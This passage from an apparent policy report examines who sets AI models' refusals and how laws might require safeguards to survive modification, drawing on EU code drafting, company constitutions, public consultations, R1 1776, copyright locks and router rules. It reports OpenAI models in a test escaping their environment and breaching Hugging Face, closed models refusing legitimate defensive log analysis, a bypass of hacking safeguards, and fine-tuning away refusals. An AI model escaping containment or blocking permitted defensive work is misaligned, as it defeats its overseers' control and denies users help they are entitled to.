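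Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process using interviews and lobbying papers. According to Euronews (2025), they concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. Civil society groups could often only react with emojis on an online platform, according to a summary of the investigation in CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. The two campaign groups also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, alleging conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting.

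Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, so their conclusion that access changed the text deserves some caution. The Commission's own announcements make the unequal access itself hard to dispute. The companies had more access partly for ordinary reasons, since they had to apply the Code and knew most about how their models worked. Other participants were happier, including the European consumer organisation BEUC, which praised the drafters' openness and thanked them for a workshop with civil society in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025). The companies also didn't get everything they wanted. Meta complained of "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper on the second draft, quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, and later refused to sign the Code.

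Europeans, unlike Californians, fought hard over the list of harms. Early drafts of the GPAI Code of Practice divided risks into those that every company with a highly capable model had to assess and "additional" ones, which the third draft relabelled "optional". The digital rights organisation CDT objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that assessing discrimination and harm to privacy was now optional, even though the AI Act mentions both. CDT's joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), made the same complaint about child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

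Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face regretted that the draft entrenched two categories of risk it considered among the most problematic.

The final Code kept a short list of mandatory risks but also included an instruction for companies to look for others. Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. So the protests seem to have had some effect.

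This was a debate about values, specifically about which dangers a company must examine. It did not settle how Larch should respond to any particular question. When the drafters discussed technical details, one of the fiercest disputes was over copyright, including which machine-readable signals a company's web crawlers must obey.

Elected governments have a limited check on the Code. If the Commission proposes making it valid throughout the EU, a committee of experts from the member states can reject the proposal by a qualified majority. Until the Code has that status, its authority comes mainly from the Commission, which picked the drafters and now enforces the Act.

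### How the companies write their own rules

What a model refuses depends largely on documents that companies write themselves. Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic staff wrote the document, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. It mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants instead of listing rules, and the company expects to keep revising it.

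OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024. On 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it announced that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI still sets firm boundaries on that judgement.

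Because these documents are public, a doctor who thinks a model withholds too much information about toxicology can check whether the company intended that and criticise its reasons. But the company does not have to reply, and it can rewrite the document without anyone else's consent. When SB 1047 was before the legislature, committee staff printed the opponents' arguments, and members had to vote in public. Neither company has to do anything comparable before it changes what its models refuse.

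### Experiments in asking the public

In the best-known attempt to let the public write a model's principles, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 what rules an AI system should follow. Participants could propose rules and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the results.

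The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for disabled people. The researchers then trained one model on each version. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests and showed similar political leanings. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased across nine social categories, such as age and disability.

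The experiment showed that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It had little effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the constitution it was then using.

The method also avoided the hardest disagreements. Participants never discussed the statements with one another, and the researchers kept only those with broad support across groups of people who tended to vote differently. They left out statements on whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty, because these split the participants. A process like this could readily confirm Larch's nerve-agent refusal, but it would probably produce no rule on explicit fiction, so the developer would still have to decide.

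OpenAI paid ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test other democratic methods. In August 2025 it reported on its own collective alignment project, in which more than 1,000 people from various countries judged possible responses to sensitive questions and explained their preferences. OpenAI found that these judgements mostly agreed with its Model Spec, and it changed the document in some places where they did not. It did not act on two of the suggested changes, on political content tailored to particular audiences and on erotica for adults.

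OpenAI had reasons for both decisions, including the risk of large-scale political manipulation. But the company kept control of the consultation. It chose the questions and the participants, and it decided which answers to adopt. One of the changes it did not adopt concerned the same kind of material as Larch's fiction refusal.

### The case for public authorship

Several philosophers and legal scholars argue that consultation of this kind is not enough when a system has power over people. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri observes that AI decisions are spreading into health care, education and law, where people cannot easily avoid them. He accepts that a company makes its model easier to scrutinise by writing down the model's principles, but argues that the principles still lack democratic legitimacy because the people subject to them did not write them.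 He proposes that citizens deliberate on an AI constitution, and that "AI courts" then apply it to concrete cases, setting precedents for use in training.

The courts are the more interesting half of the proposal. Almost any group of citizens would agree that a model must not help with nerve agents, but that would give Larch's developer little guidance on pesticides. A court could hear from a toxicologist, a doctor and a teacher, then publish a decision that developers could follow. However, it would be slow, and chemistry alone has a great many borderline questions.

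Abiri's argument is stronger when a model is harder to avoid. A student whom Larch refuses can open a textbook or try a competitor, but someone whose hospital or court relies on a single system cannot. The argument is also stronger if a few companies supply nearly everyone and the law makes their models' refusals difficult to remove.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues that those who hold power must be entitled to hold it and must exercise it through proper procedures. They must also be able to explain their decisions, so that reasonably competent members of the community can tell whether both conditions are met. Anthropic's constitution partly provides this explanation. However, Larch's developer could explain very well why it refuses pesticide questions and still have no answer for a student who asked why a company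 should decide that for the whole country.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, sets a standard that a company could meet more easily. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) argues that people will go on disagreeing about morality, so designers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than for the one true moral theory. The principles must be justifiable to the public, but the public doesn't have to write them.

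The nerve-agent refusal easily meets Gabriel's standard. The fiction refusal probably doesn't, since many thoughtful adults see nothing wrong with explicit novels. Larch's balanced answers on abortion are a closer case. People who disagree about abortion might still agree that a model used by millions should not take sides, but some on each side would reply that the question is too important for neutrality.

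### The case that existing institutions are enough

Defenders of survival duties can answer that democracies often delegate details. Two witnesses with two minutes each could not have worked out which facts about pesticides are dangerous, and no legislature could keep such a list up to date. On this view, people accountable to voters need only set the aim and be able to correct the results. SB 1047's board would have met that test reasonably well, because elected officials would have appointed its members and could have dismissed them.

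This is a better defense of a company's choice of safeguard than of its choice of how much useful help with chemistry to give up. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required anyone outside the company to review how many harmless questions a refusal safeguard blocked, so officials might never have learned of a problem to correct.

Defenders can also point to broad agreement on the harms. SB 1047's fiercest critics did not dispute that mass-casualty attacks were worth preventing, and even the weather company's founder wanted harmful uses of AI to be illegal. But people who agree that an attack would be terrible can still disagree about how likely it is, or how much to sacrifice to prevent it. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, dismissed the dangers in the bill as "speculative fiction". The lack of complaints from lobbyists about a definition is also only weak evidence of what the public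 thinks of it.

The most persuasive reply is that if the law lets anyone remove Larch's nerve-agent refusal, the decision passes to whoever alters the model, not to the public. A hobbyist who posts a copy without the refusal imposes a risk on everyone whom an attack might kill, and those people had no more say in the hobbyist's decision than in the original safeguard. Senator Scott Wiener made a related point about the companies in a statement from his office after the veto, which he called a setback for people who want oversight of corporations "making critical decisions" that affect the public.

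This justification works for catastrophes because the people at risk have not agreed to the risk, but it does not apply to fiction. When a novelist teaches Larch to write sex scenes, the change mostly affects the novelist and willing readers, and a democracy can leave such choices to individuals without voting on which choice is right. A legal duty to preserve the developer's refusal would need a much better justification for fiction.

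Larch's answers on abortion fall between the two. A user who retrains a private copy to argue for one side harms nobody. If a campaign uses the same copy to run thousands of fake accounts, it affects other voters, who have a fair claim to a say in the rules. But they could ask their legislators to ban the fake accounts, and the ban would be the same however Larch's developer had originally worded its answers.

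## What would people who modify models lose, and what have similar laws done elsewhere?

A duty to make safeguards survive modification would barely affect most people who modify models if it covered only safeguards against mass-casualty weapons. If it covered every safeguard, it could stop them from correcting model behavior that reflects the developer's politics or taste. Cybersecurity is the hardest case because lawmakers have named cyberattacks among the harms to prevent, but people who defend computers need much of the same help as people who attack them. Two older American rules, on digital locks and Wi-Fi routers, give some idea of what happens when the law backs a manufacturer's technical limits.

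### Retraining a censored model

DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors. When researchers asked it how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chip company Nvidia, it made no forecast and repeated China's claim to the island, according to eWeek.

In 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1. Perplexity's experts identified about 300 censored subjects, and the company then retrained the model using 40,000 user prompts, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. The new version answered a question about Nvidia with a financial analysis that included possible Chinese retaliation, such as export bans and cyberattacks.

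Perplexity wrote more than 1,000 questions in several languages to test its modified model, according to *R1 1776*, the model's page on Hugging Face. Human annotators and AI models judged how often the model dodged a question or gave a sanitised answer. Perplexity also found that it did as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning tests.

Outside researchers found censorship that Perplexity had missed. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller R1 1776, with 70 billion weights, using a program that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss. They also tested a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. The compressed copy refused ten groups of subjects that the full-precision model did not refuse. Perplexity's commercial service ran a compressed copy, so its customers got some of the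 censorship that the company had advertised removing. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

People routinely compress models to run them on cheaper hardware. In this case, compression undid Perplexity's changes and brought back the original developer's choices, so Perplexity, as the modifier, also had trouble making a value choice last.

It is unclear whether the model still refused dangerous requests after the retraining. The compressed copy refused questions about weapons and explosives, but it also still refused the political questions, so it is weak evidence of how the full-precision version behaves.

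If China required DeepSeek to make all its safeguards survive modification, and DeepSeek knew how, Perplexity could not have published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 with the censorship removed. A rule that protects safeguards regardless of their purpose protects censorship as well as refusals to help with nerve agents. SB 1047 and the EU's Code of Practice would not have had this effect, because they name the catastrophes they aim to prevent, and censoring discussion of Tiananmen Square prevents none of them.

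Perplexity calls its version, R1 1776, unbiased, but someone still had to decide what a good answer about Taiwan looks like. The modification replaced one company's value choice with another's, and users gained the ability to choose between them.

### A security team that closed models would not help

Hugging Face's trouble with closed models in July 2026 is harder to dismiss, because it concerned a subject that catastrophe laws do cover. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI-driven intruder got in through a malicious dataset and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company wanted to use AI models to work out what had happened from the log of more than 17,000 events that the intruder left.

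The log was full of real attack commands, which set off the safeguards of closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to CBS News. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The attacker's data and the passwords and keys it referred to never left the company's systems.

Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) quotes the former White House AI adviser David Sacks as writing that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security". Yet in June the Trump administration had used export controls to block two Anthropic models, after reports that someone had got round one model's safeguards on hacking. The government had thus just penalised Anthropic heavily for a safeguard that looked too weak, and it had no comparable penalty for one that was too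 strict. These accounts do not establish that the June order caused the July refusals, but the order is an example of the pressure towards excessive caution.

Hugging Face was more careful than Sacks. It wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It also did not report altering GLM-5.2, so the benefit came from having a capable model that no outside company could switch off or filter. A duty to make safeguards survive modification would have hindered Hugging Face only if GLM-5.2's developer had trained the model to refuse such work and made that refusal hard to remove.

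That could happen under a narrow law. SB 1047 also covered cyberattacks, so a cautious developer might have tried to make refusals about hacking as durable as refusals about nerve agents. A legislature that wants to protect defenders therefore can't rely on a short list of catastrophes.

Developers of closed models can also relax safeguards for defenders. After the intrusion, OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations access for cybersecurity work, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*. Such a programme lets the developer check who is asking first. But a firm that needs access as soon as it discovers an intruder must have joined already, and small firms may not qualify.

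The same incident also illustrates the danger to third parties. The intruders were OpenAI's own models, running in a test that Hugging Face had never agreed to be part of. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in third-party software and used it to get from a closed test environment to the open internet. It adds that today's models are increasingly capable of complex hacking, particularly when someone removes the safeguards against it.

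### Should every community have its own model?

In his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford bluntly defended changing a model's values. Hartford publishes altered models and wrote the essay because people kept asking how to make them. He explained that many open models of the time had learned from ChatGPT's answers and had picked up OpenAI's refusals and political leanings. OpenAI's choices had therefore spread to other developers' models without any law requiring it.

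Hartford argued that American popular culture is not the only culture, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model. He called this "composable alignment", alignment being the values that training gives a model. Refusals also get in the way of lawful work, such as writing a novel with murderers in it. Hartford also wrote that because people own their computers, a model running on someone's computer should do what that person wants, as a toaster or a car does.

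This argument is persuasive for Larch's answers on abortion. A Catholic school might retrain the imaginary model to explain the Church's teaching, and a reproductive rights group might retrain it to argue the opposite. Each would have a model that suits its purpose, and anyone who prefers the balanced original could still use it. A duty to preserve the original answers would deny both groups such a model, mainly to protect a balance that one company had designed.

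But Hartford went further and argued that a community can build its own alignment only on a model that has none, which would mean starting from a Larch that helps with nerve agents. It is not obvious why this would be necessary. Perplexity started from a model with many refusals and changed the ones it disliked. A religious school could do the same, or start from a model whose developer had left dangerous chemistry out of the training data.

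Hartford conceded that popular public services should resist dangerous questions, and that spreading bomb-making instructions is not a worthy goal. But he defended asking out of curiosity how to build a bomb, and told readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model, just as they are with a knife or a lighter.

Holding someone responsible after a chemical attack does little for the victims, while a person with a knife can hurt only a few people before someone intervenes. People already use modified image models to make sexual abuse material, which harms children who had no say in the modification.

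Misuse of a model on a private computer may go unnoticed by anyone else. CBS News contrasts this with a case in which Anthropic discovered people using Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would probably never have known.

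### The open-weights dispute of summer 2026

These arguments reached Washington in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it suspected of training on American models' outputs.

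Nvidia organised an open letter in reply, dated 24 July. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is a later copy with many more signatures, including those of Google and OpenAI, which had not signed at first. The companies argued that open weights give customers "greater control" by letting them keep their own data, adapt a model to their needs, run it wherever they like and avoid depending on one supplier.

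This claim is narrower than Hartford's. The companies were thinking of businesses, hospitals and universities that want to own what they build, and did not mention changing a model's moral or political views. A hospital could have nearly all of this control even if nobody could remove Larch's refusal to help with nerve agents.

The companies also conceded that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They opposed responding with a ban, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They preferred protections tied to demonstrated harms, an approach that suits risks that cause small harms before large ones but works poorly for biological weapons, where the first demonstrated harm could be a catastrophe.

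Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control, but not with its claim that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

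Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He wrote that whether open models are more dangerous should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale training on other companies' models.

How a testing requirement affects survival duties depends almost entirely on what testers do to the model before they test it. If they test Larch only as its developer releases it, Larch will refuse to help with nerve agents and pass, and the hobbyist's altered copy will escape scrutiny. If they try to remove the refusal by fine-tuning before they measure the danger, Amodei's proposal becomes close to the EU Code's rule. In his statement, Amodei does not specify which kind of test he meant. He mentions early research by Anthropic and AE Studio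 on training models in separable modules, which might make open weights safer.

Critics, including Sacks according to Axios, accused Anthropic of protecting its business, since it sells access to closed models and has released no open ones. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argued that restrictions would simply ensure that the world's open software was built on Chinese models. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American companies from competition but denied that this was his aim. The letter's signatories also had interests at stake, as Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Hugging Face hosts the models.

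Masnick's point also applies to a duty to make safeguards survive modification. If only American developers had to make refusals durable, an attacker could download a Chinese model instead, and the losers would mainly be Americans who modify models for ordinary reasons. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

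### How section 1201 protects digital locks

American copyright law offers the closest tested precedent for giving a company's technical limits legal force. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, bans bypassing technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work. It also bans selling tools designed to bypass them.

Congress passed the DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks to protect films, music and software from copying. But the statute lets manufacturers decide what their locks prevent, and almost every modern machine contains copyrighted software. In *US Copyright Office now accepting petitions for DMCA exemptions*, Kerwin (2026) explains that the ban applies even to otherwise lawful uses unless an exemption covers them, and that critics accuse manufacturers of using it to restrict repairs.

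Some makers of 3D printers, for instance, use locks to control which materials customers print with. Without an exemption, a customer who bypassed the lock on the printer's software could break federal law, even though using a different plastic doesn't infringe copyright and legislators never voted on which plastics people may use.

Two federal appeals courts read section 1201 narrowly in 2004. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink*, a maker of garage-door openers sued a rival whose universal remote also worked with its openers, arguing that the remote bypassed a lock on the openers' software. The court ruled for Skylink, holding that section 1201 covers only bypassing that has a reasonable relationship to copyright infringement, and that homeowners were entitled to use the software they had bought.

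In *Lexmark v. Static Control*, Lexmark had put a chip in some of its toner cartridges so that its printers would reject refilled ones, and Static Control sold a chip that imitated it. A lower court ordered Static Control to stop. The appeals court lifted the order, partly because it reasoned that Lexmark's lock did not really control access to the printer's software, since anyone who owned the printer could already read that software from its memory.

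In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the appeals court that covers California declined to follow *Chamberlain* and held that bypassing an access lock can be illegal without any link to infringement. Companies can therefore enforce some locks there that the *Chamberlain* court would not have protected.

Section 1201 probably does not stop a novelist from fine-tuning an open-weight Larch to write sex scenes. Under the reasoning in *Lexmark*, a person who has downloaded the weights already has access to all of them, and a trained refusal limits only what the model will write. Whether anyone owns a copyright in a model's weights is also unsettled. Section 1201 would be much more likely to apply if a developer encrypted part of a model and sold the key.

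### Exemptions that people must keep asking for

Congress foresaw that locks might block lawful uses, so it let the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's advice. The people who want an exemption must show that the ban is more likely than not to harm lawful uses during the next three years. The final rule in the Federal Register (2024) describes the most recent completed round:

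1. In June 2023 the Copyright Office invited petitions. It received 38 to renew existing exemptions and 11 for new or broader ones.
2. It grouped the new requests into seven classes and took about 50 written submissions.
3. In April 2024 it held three days of hearings with 41 people from 19 groups.
4. The exemptions took effect on 28 October 2024, almost 17 months after the start.

The successful petitioners included university researchers who wanted to share collections of texts for computer analysis and vehicle owners who wanted their own vehicles' data. Two repair groups, supported by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, asked for the right to repair commercial and industrial equipment. The Office granted it only for equipment that shops and restaurants use to prepare food, because it found too little evidence about other machines.

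Exemptions can also disappear by accident. In 2021 the Office found good reason to let disabled players bypass locks to use alternative video game controllers, and urged Congress to make this permanent. Nobody petitioned to renew the exemption in 2023, so it lapsed.

One group in the 2024 round wanted to study whether generative AI systems produce biased, sexually explicit or infringing material, but feared that bypassing a platform's safeguards, such as account checks, would violate section 1201. A Commerce Department agency supported an exemption, while opponents called the request too broad and premature.

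The Copyright Office refused to grant an exemption for AI security research. It accepted that the research was important but concluded that the researchers' real obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. Suzy Wilson, a lawyer at the Office, told IPWatchdog (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024) that the decision did not judge the research and that the matter was "not within the scope of 1201". Companies can still close researchers' accounts, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning good news because the Office clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201.

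The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) lists 43 renewal petitions and ten classes of new or disputed requests for the next round, with the first comments due on 7 December 2026. Any renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Freedom for Hacking!!1* (2026) reports that the group, which had already won exemptions for routers and televisions, had to apply for all of them again.

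The comparison with AI fails because section 1201 binds the person who bypasses a lock, while a survival duty binds the company that makes the model. The novelist who defeats Larch's fiction refusal would break no law under a survival duty, but the duty could still be more restrictive in practice. Many digital locks are weak, and it is mainly the law that stops people from breaking them, so a tinkerer with an exemption from section 1201 can often get through. A survival duty would push the developer to build a lock that skilled people cannot break, and legal permission would not help the novelist get past it.

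Section 1201 also mainly protects copyright owners' income. A duty to prevent chemical attacks protects lives, so it could justify greater restrictions on users. It could still burden lawful users as Section 1201 did, when they lost rights by default and had to win them back through exemptions, one device at a time.

### What happened when a regulator told router makers to lock their radios

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio use, has set a precedent that does bind the maker. A Wi-Fi router's software controls which frequencies it uses and how strongly it transmits, and the wrong settings can make it interfere with other equipment, including radar. In March 2015 the FCC issued software security requirements intended to stop users from changing these settings.

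Many people replace their router's software with an open-source version to improve its performance or security. According to the digital rights group EFF, the requirements unintentionally locked open-source developers out of routers entirely.

The manufacturer TP-Link became the best-known case. Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation* reports that several of its routers had a user setting that let them transmit above their approved power on some channels. Users could do this by setting the router to a different country. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016) explains that TP-Link's fix blocked all changes to the software, including changes to the country setting. The FCC objected that this went too far.

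In the settlement of August 2016, TP-Link paid $200,000 and agreed to work with outside programmers and chip makers on letting customers install other software. EFF welcomed this as a requirement to allow such software, but the FCC's wording, quoted in Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers*, committed the company only to "investigate" security solutions for certain routers. Techdirt also points out that the FCC used TP-Link's violation in the 2.4 GHz band to help fix a problem with the 2015 requirements, which covered the 5 GHz band.

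A public body had named one legitimate aim, and the easiest way for a company to meet it was to lock everything. Larch's refusals have the same bundling problem, though the machine in this case is simpler.

The FCC could object because it supervised the company and because locking only the radio was at least technically plausible. SB 1047 gave California's attorney general no comparable power, and AI developers do not yet know how to lock one refusal while leaving the rest of the model open to modification.

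## How could a law require lasting safeguards without fixing a developer's other values?

A law can avoid protecting a developer's other preferences if it names the harms to prevent, measures how dangerous a model is once somebody has removed its refusals, and leaves people free to change everything else. SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice each do only part of this. Even a carefully drafted law would leave the developer some important decisions, including whether to publish the weights.

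### Original developers, modifiers or the courts

Williams and colleagues compared three approaches to risky modifications, which a government could also combine.

A government could put duties on the few original developers, many of which already test for risky modifications or limit fine-tuning through their APIs. But under such a law, the regulator could not act against someone else who made a model dangerous by modifying it. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do forbidden fine-tuning, or overreact by banning modification altogether. Many duties, such as monitoring customers' fine-tuning and revoking their access, are impractical once the weights are public.

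Duties on modifiers would let the regulator step in directly, and well-meaning modifiers would know what to do. But the regime would be much larger and would burden start-ups most. A modifier may also know too little about the original model to judge the risk.

The third approach is to pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, the law on compensation for harm. Courts can deal with dangers that legislators did not foresee. They act only after harm has happened, which limits overregulation, but compensation does little to make up for a chemical attack. Victims would also struggle to prove that a developer had been careless. Guidance is cheap to issue and lets a government test a rule before making it compulsory, and courts may use it to judge whether a developer took reasonable care.

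Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance in any case. They say governments that regulate original developers should also require them to identify which modifications would create unacceptable risk and to guard against these where feasible. Governments would impose duties on modifiers only later, if modified models kept causing harm.

### Which modifiers should have duties?

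Ideally, a modifier would have duties only if the change had made, or would probably make, the risk unacceptable, and if regulating the modifier as well as the original developer would meaningfully reduce that risk. Williams and colleagues looked for criteria that a regulator could measure. A company's size is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger. A computing threshold, like the EU's one-third rule, misses modifications that remove safeguards with little computing. A gain in dangerous capability is a better indicator, but someone has to test the modified model to detect it.

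They suggest three questions:

1. Is the original model regulated?
2. Has the modifier knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way?
3. If not, does the modifier have another reason to think the change could have made the risk unacceptable?

A warning from the original developer could be such a reason, as could heavy use of computing power, perhaps a tenth of the threshold for regulating the original model. Anyone who answers yes to the first question and to either of the others would have to register with a regulator and show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had added protection.

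The pharmaceutical company that spent $12 million on Larch, the imaginary model, had no duties under SB 1047. Under this rule it would at least have to consider the risk, because it used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of that bill's threshold. The hobbyist who removed the nerve-agent refusal would have to register, though someone who does that on purpose may not comply. A hospital that weakened the refusal by accident would probably have no duties.

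The novelist's case is awkward because removing the fiction refusal is deliberate and the second question does not specify which safeguards count. Williams and colleagues would exempt modifiers if the original developer had shown that the model posed no unacceptable risk even without safeguards, but Larch would not qualify. The novelist might therefore have to tell a government office about a plan to write sex scenes. Limiting the second question to safeguards against harms listed in the statute would solve this.

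Other industries already regulate changes that somebody makes after the original product has left its maker. Williams and colleagues draw these comparisons:

| Industry | Existing rule | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | A generic drug's maker must show that it is equivalent to the original. In the EU and Britain, major changes to a licensed drug need approval, while minor ones need only a notification. | A modifier shows that the new version meets the original's safety benchmarks |
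| Aviation | Anyone who modifies a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate covering the change and its effect on the whole aircraft | An evaluator tests the whole modified model, with little or no oversight of minor changes |
| Chemicals | In the EU, sellers of chemicals that can be made into explosives must check that buyers have a legitimate purpose, and report suspicious orders | A developer vets customers before allowing significant modifications |
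| Food | EU businesses must know who supplied each product and whom they sold it to | A modifier records which model it started from and what it changed |

Aviation rules are probably the best guide on values, because they treat a change as minor if it does not appreciably affect features such as weight, strength or reliability. By analogy, removing Larch's fiction refusal would be a minor change because it does not make a chemical attack any easier. The chemicals rule is the hardest to transfer, because it relies on sellers refusing some sales of fertiliser, and a developer that publishes weights has no buyers to check.

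### What should the duty cover?

The simplest way to avoid writing a developer's preferences into law is to require safeguards only against a closed list of harms. SB 1047 nearly did this, but its list ended with a catch-all for other harms of comparable severity. Without the catch-all, a developer could be surer of its duties, and nobody could stretch the list to cover fiction. But the law would not cover a danger that legislators had failed to foresee. Legislators could let an agency add a harm for a year, with the addition lapsing unless they voted to keep it.

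The next choice is whether to test the model's behaviour or its capability. A behavioural rule might require Larch to keep refusing 500 chemical weapons questions after a set amount of fine-tuning. No developer can reliably meet such a rule, and trying to might make all of Larch's refusals harder to remove, including those unrelated to chemical weapons. In a capability test, testers remove the refusals and then measure how much the altered model would help an attacker, much as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. Larch could pass without durable refusals if it had too little knowledge of chemistry to be useful.

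This seems to be the most important choice for keeping a company's values out of the law, because the duty applies to the danger rather than to any trained behaviour. However, it is expensive, testers can miss a method that somebody discovers later, and someone must decide how much help is too much.

An express right to change everything else could be weak or strong. The weak form says that the law does not require a developer to preserve any behaviour outside the list. This would impose almost no burden, but it would not stop a cautious developer from locking more than it needs to. The strong form forbids the developer from making other behaviours harder to change than the required protection demands. The FCC's settlement with TP-Link over router software is a limited precedent. The strong form depends on whether developers can separate one safeguard from another. They can do this fairly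 well for knowledge, but have not shown that they can do it for refusals. A developer that could not do it would have to keep its weights private.

Exemptions for research and defence are hard to design because legal permission, as under section 1201, would not give a laboratory that studies nerve-agent antidotes the chemistry that Larch never learned. The laboratory would need a different version of the model. A law could require developers to supply one to vetted users, and a public office could do the vetting so that a company's commercial interests did not determine who got access.

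The American government improvised something similar in June 2026, when it restricted two Anthropic models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the Commerce Department acted by unpublished letter and exempted "certain trusted partners" in a second letter two weeks later. Exemptions can evidently come quickly, but a small hospital could not have learned from an unpublished letter how to qualify, so a statute should set out the criteria and allow appeals.

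An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider a rule written with little evidence. California's AI Transparency Act already sets one exemption, for assistive technology, to expire in 2029. But training decisions made under a rule outlast it. If Larch's developer removed pesticide toxicology to comply with a rule that later expired, the published model would still lack that knowledge, and modifiers would have to restore it at their own expense.

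### Who should set the standard?

A public body could write the tests and set the acceptable level of danger, so a court would not have to consider what three or four competitors do. The FRONTIER Act would partly work this way, with the Commerce Department setting minimum requirements. *Responsibility follows control*, a blog essay on dri.es, compares this with how cars are regulated. The government sets safety standards, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them, and drivers must pass a separate test. Cars are a better comparison for a general-purpose model than drugs are, because regulators approve a drug for particular uses.

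Public standards are slow to write and need experts, whom AI companies can usually pay more than governments can. They can also depend indirectly on private choices. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that China's draft export controls of October 2026 use several technical thresholds to identify advanced models, including a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The people who design those leaderboards would therefore help decide which models the state controls.

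A government can also impose its own values, as DeepSeek's censored R1 showed. If officials had to approve Larch before its developer could publish the weights, they might delay it because they disliked its answers on abortion. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. A deadline for the official decision and a quick appeal to a court would be sensible protections. A narrow test would also help, because officials who may consider only chemical weapons would have no lawful reason to ask about the model's answers on abortion.

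### Duties that follow knowledge and control

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that people's duties should depend on what they know and control. He criticises lawmakers for assuming that one company makes a product, distributes it and controls what happens afterwards, which is often untrue of open-source projects. He does not think these projects should be exempt from regulation. His main example is a California law on children's ages.

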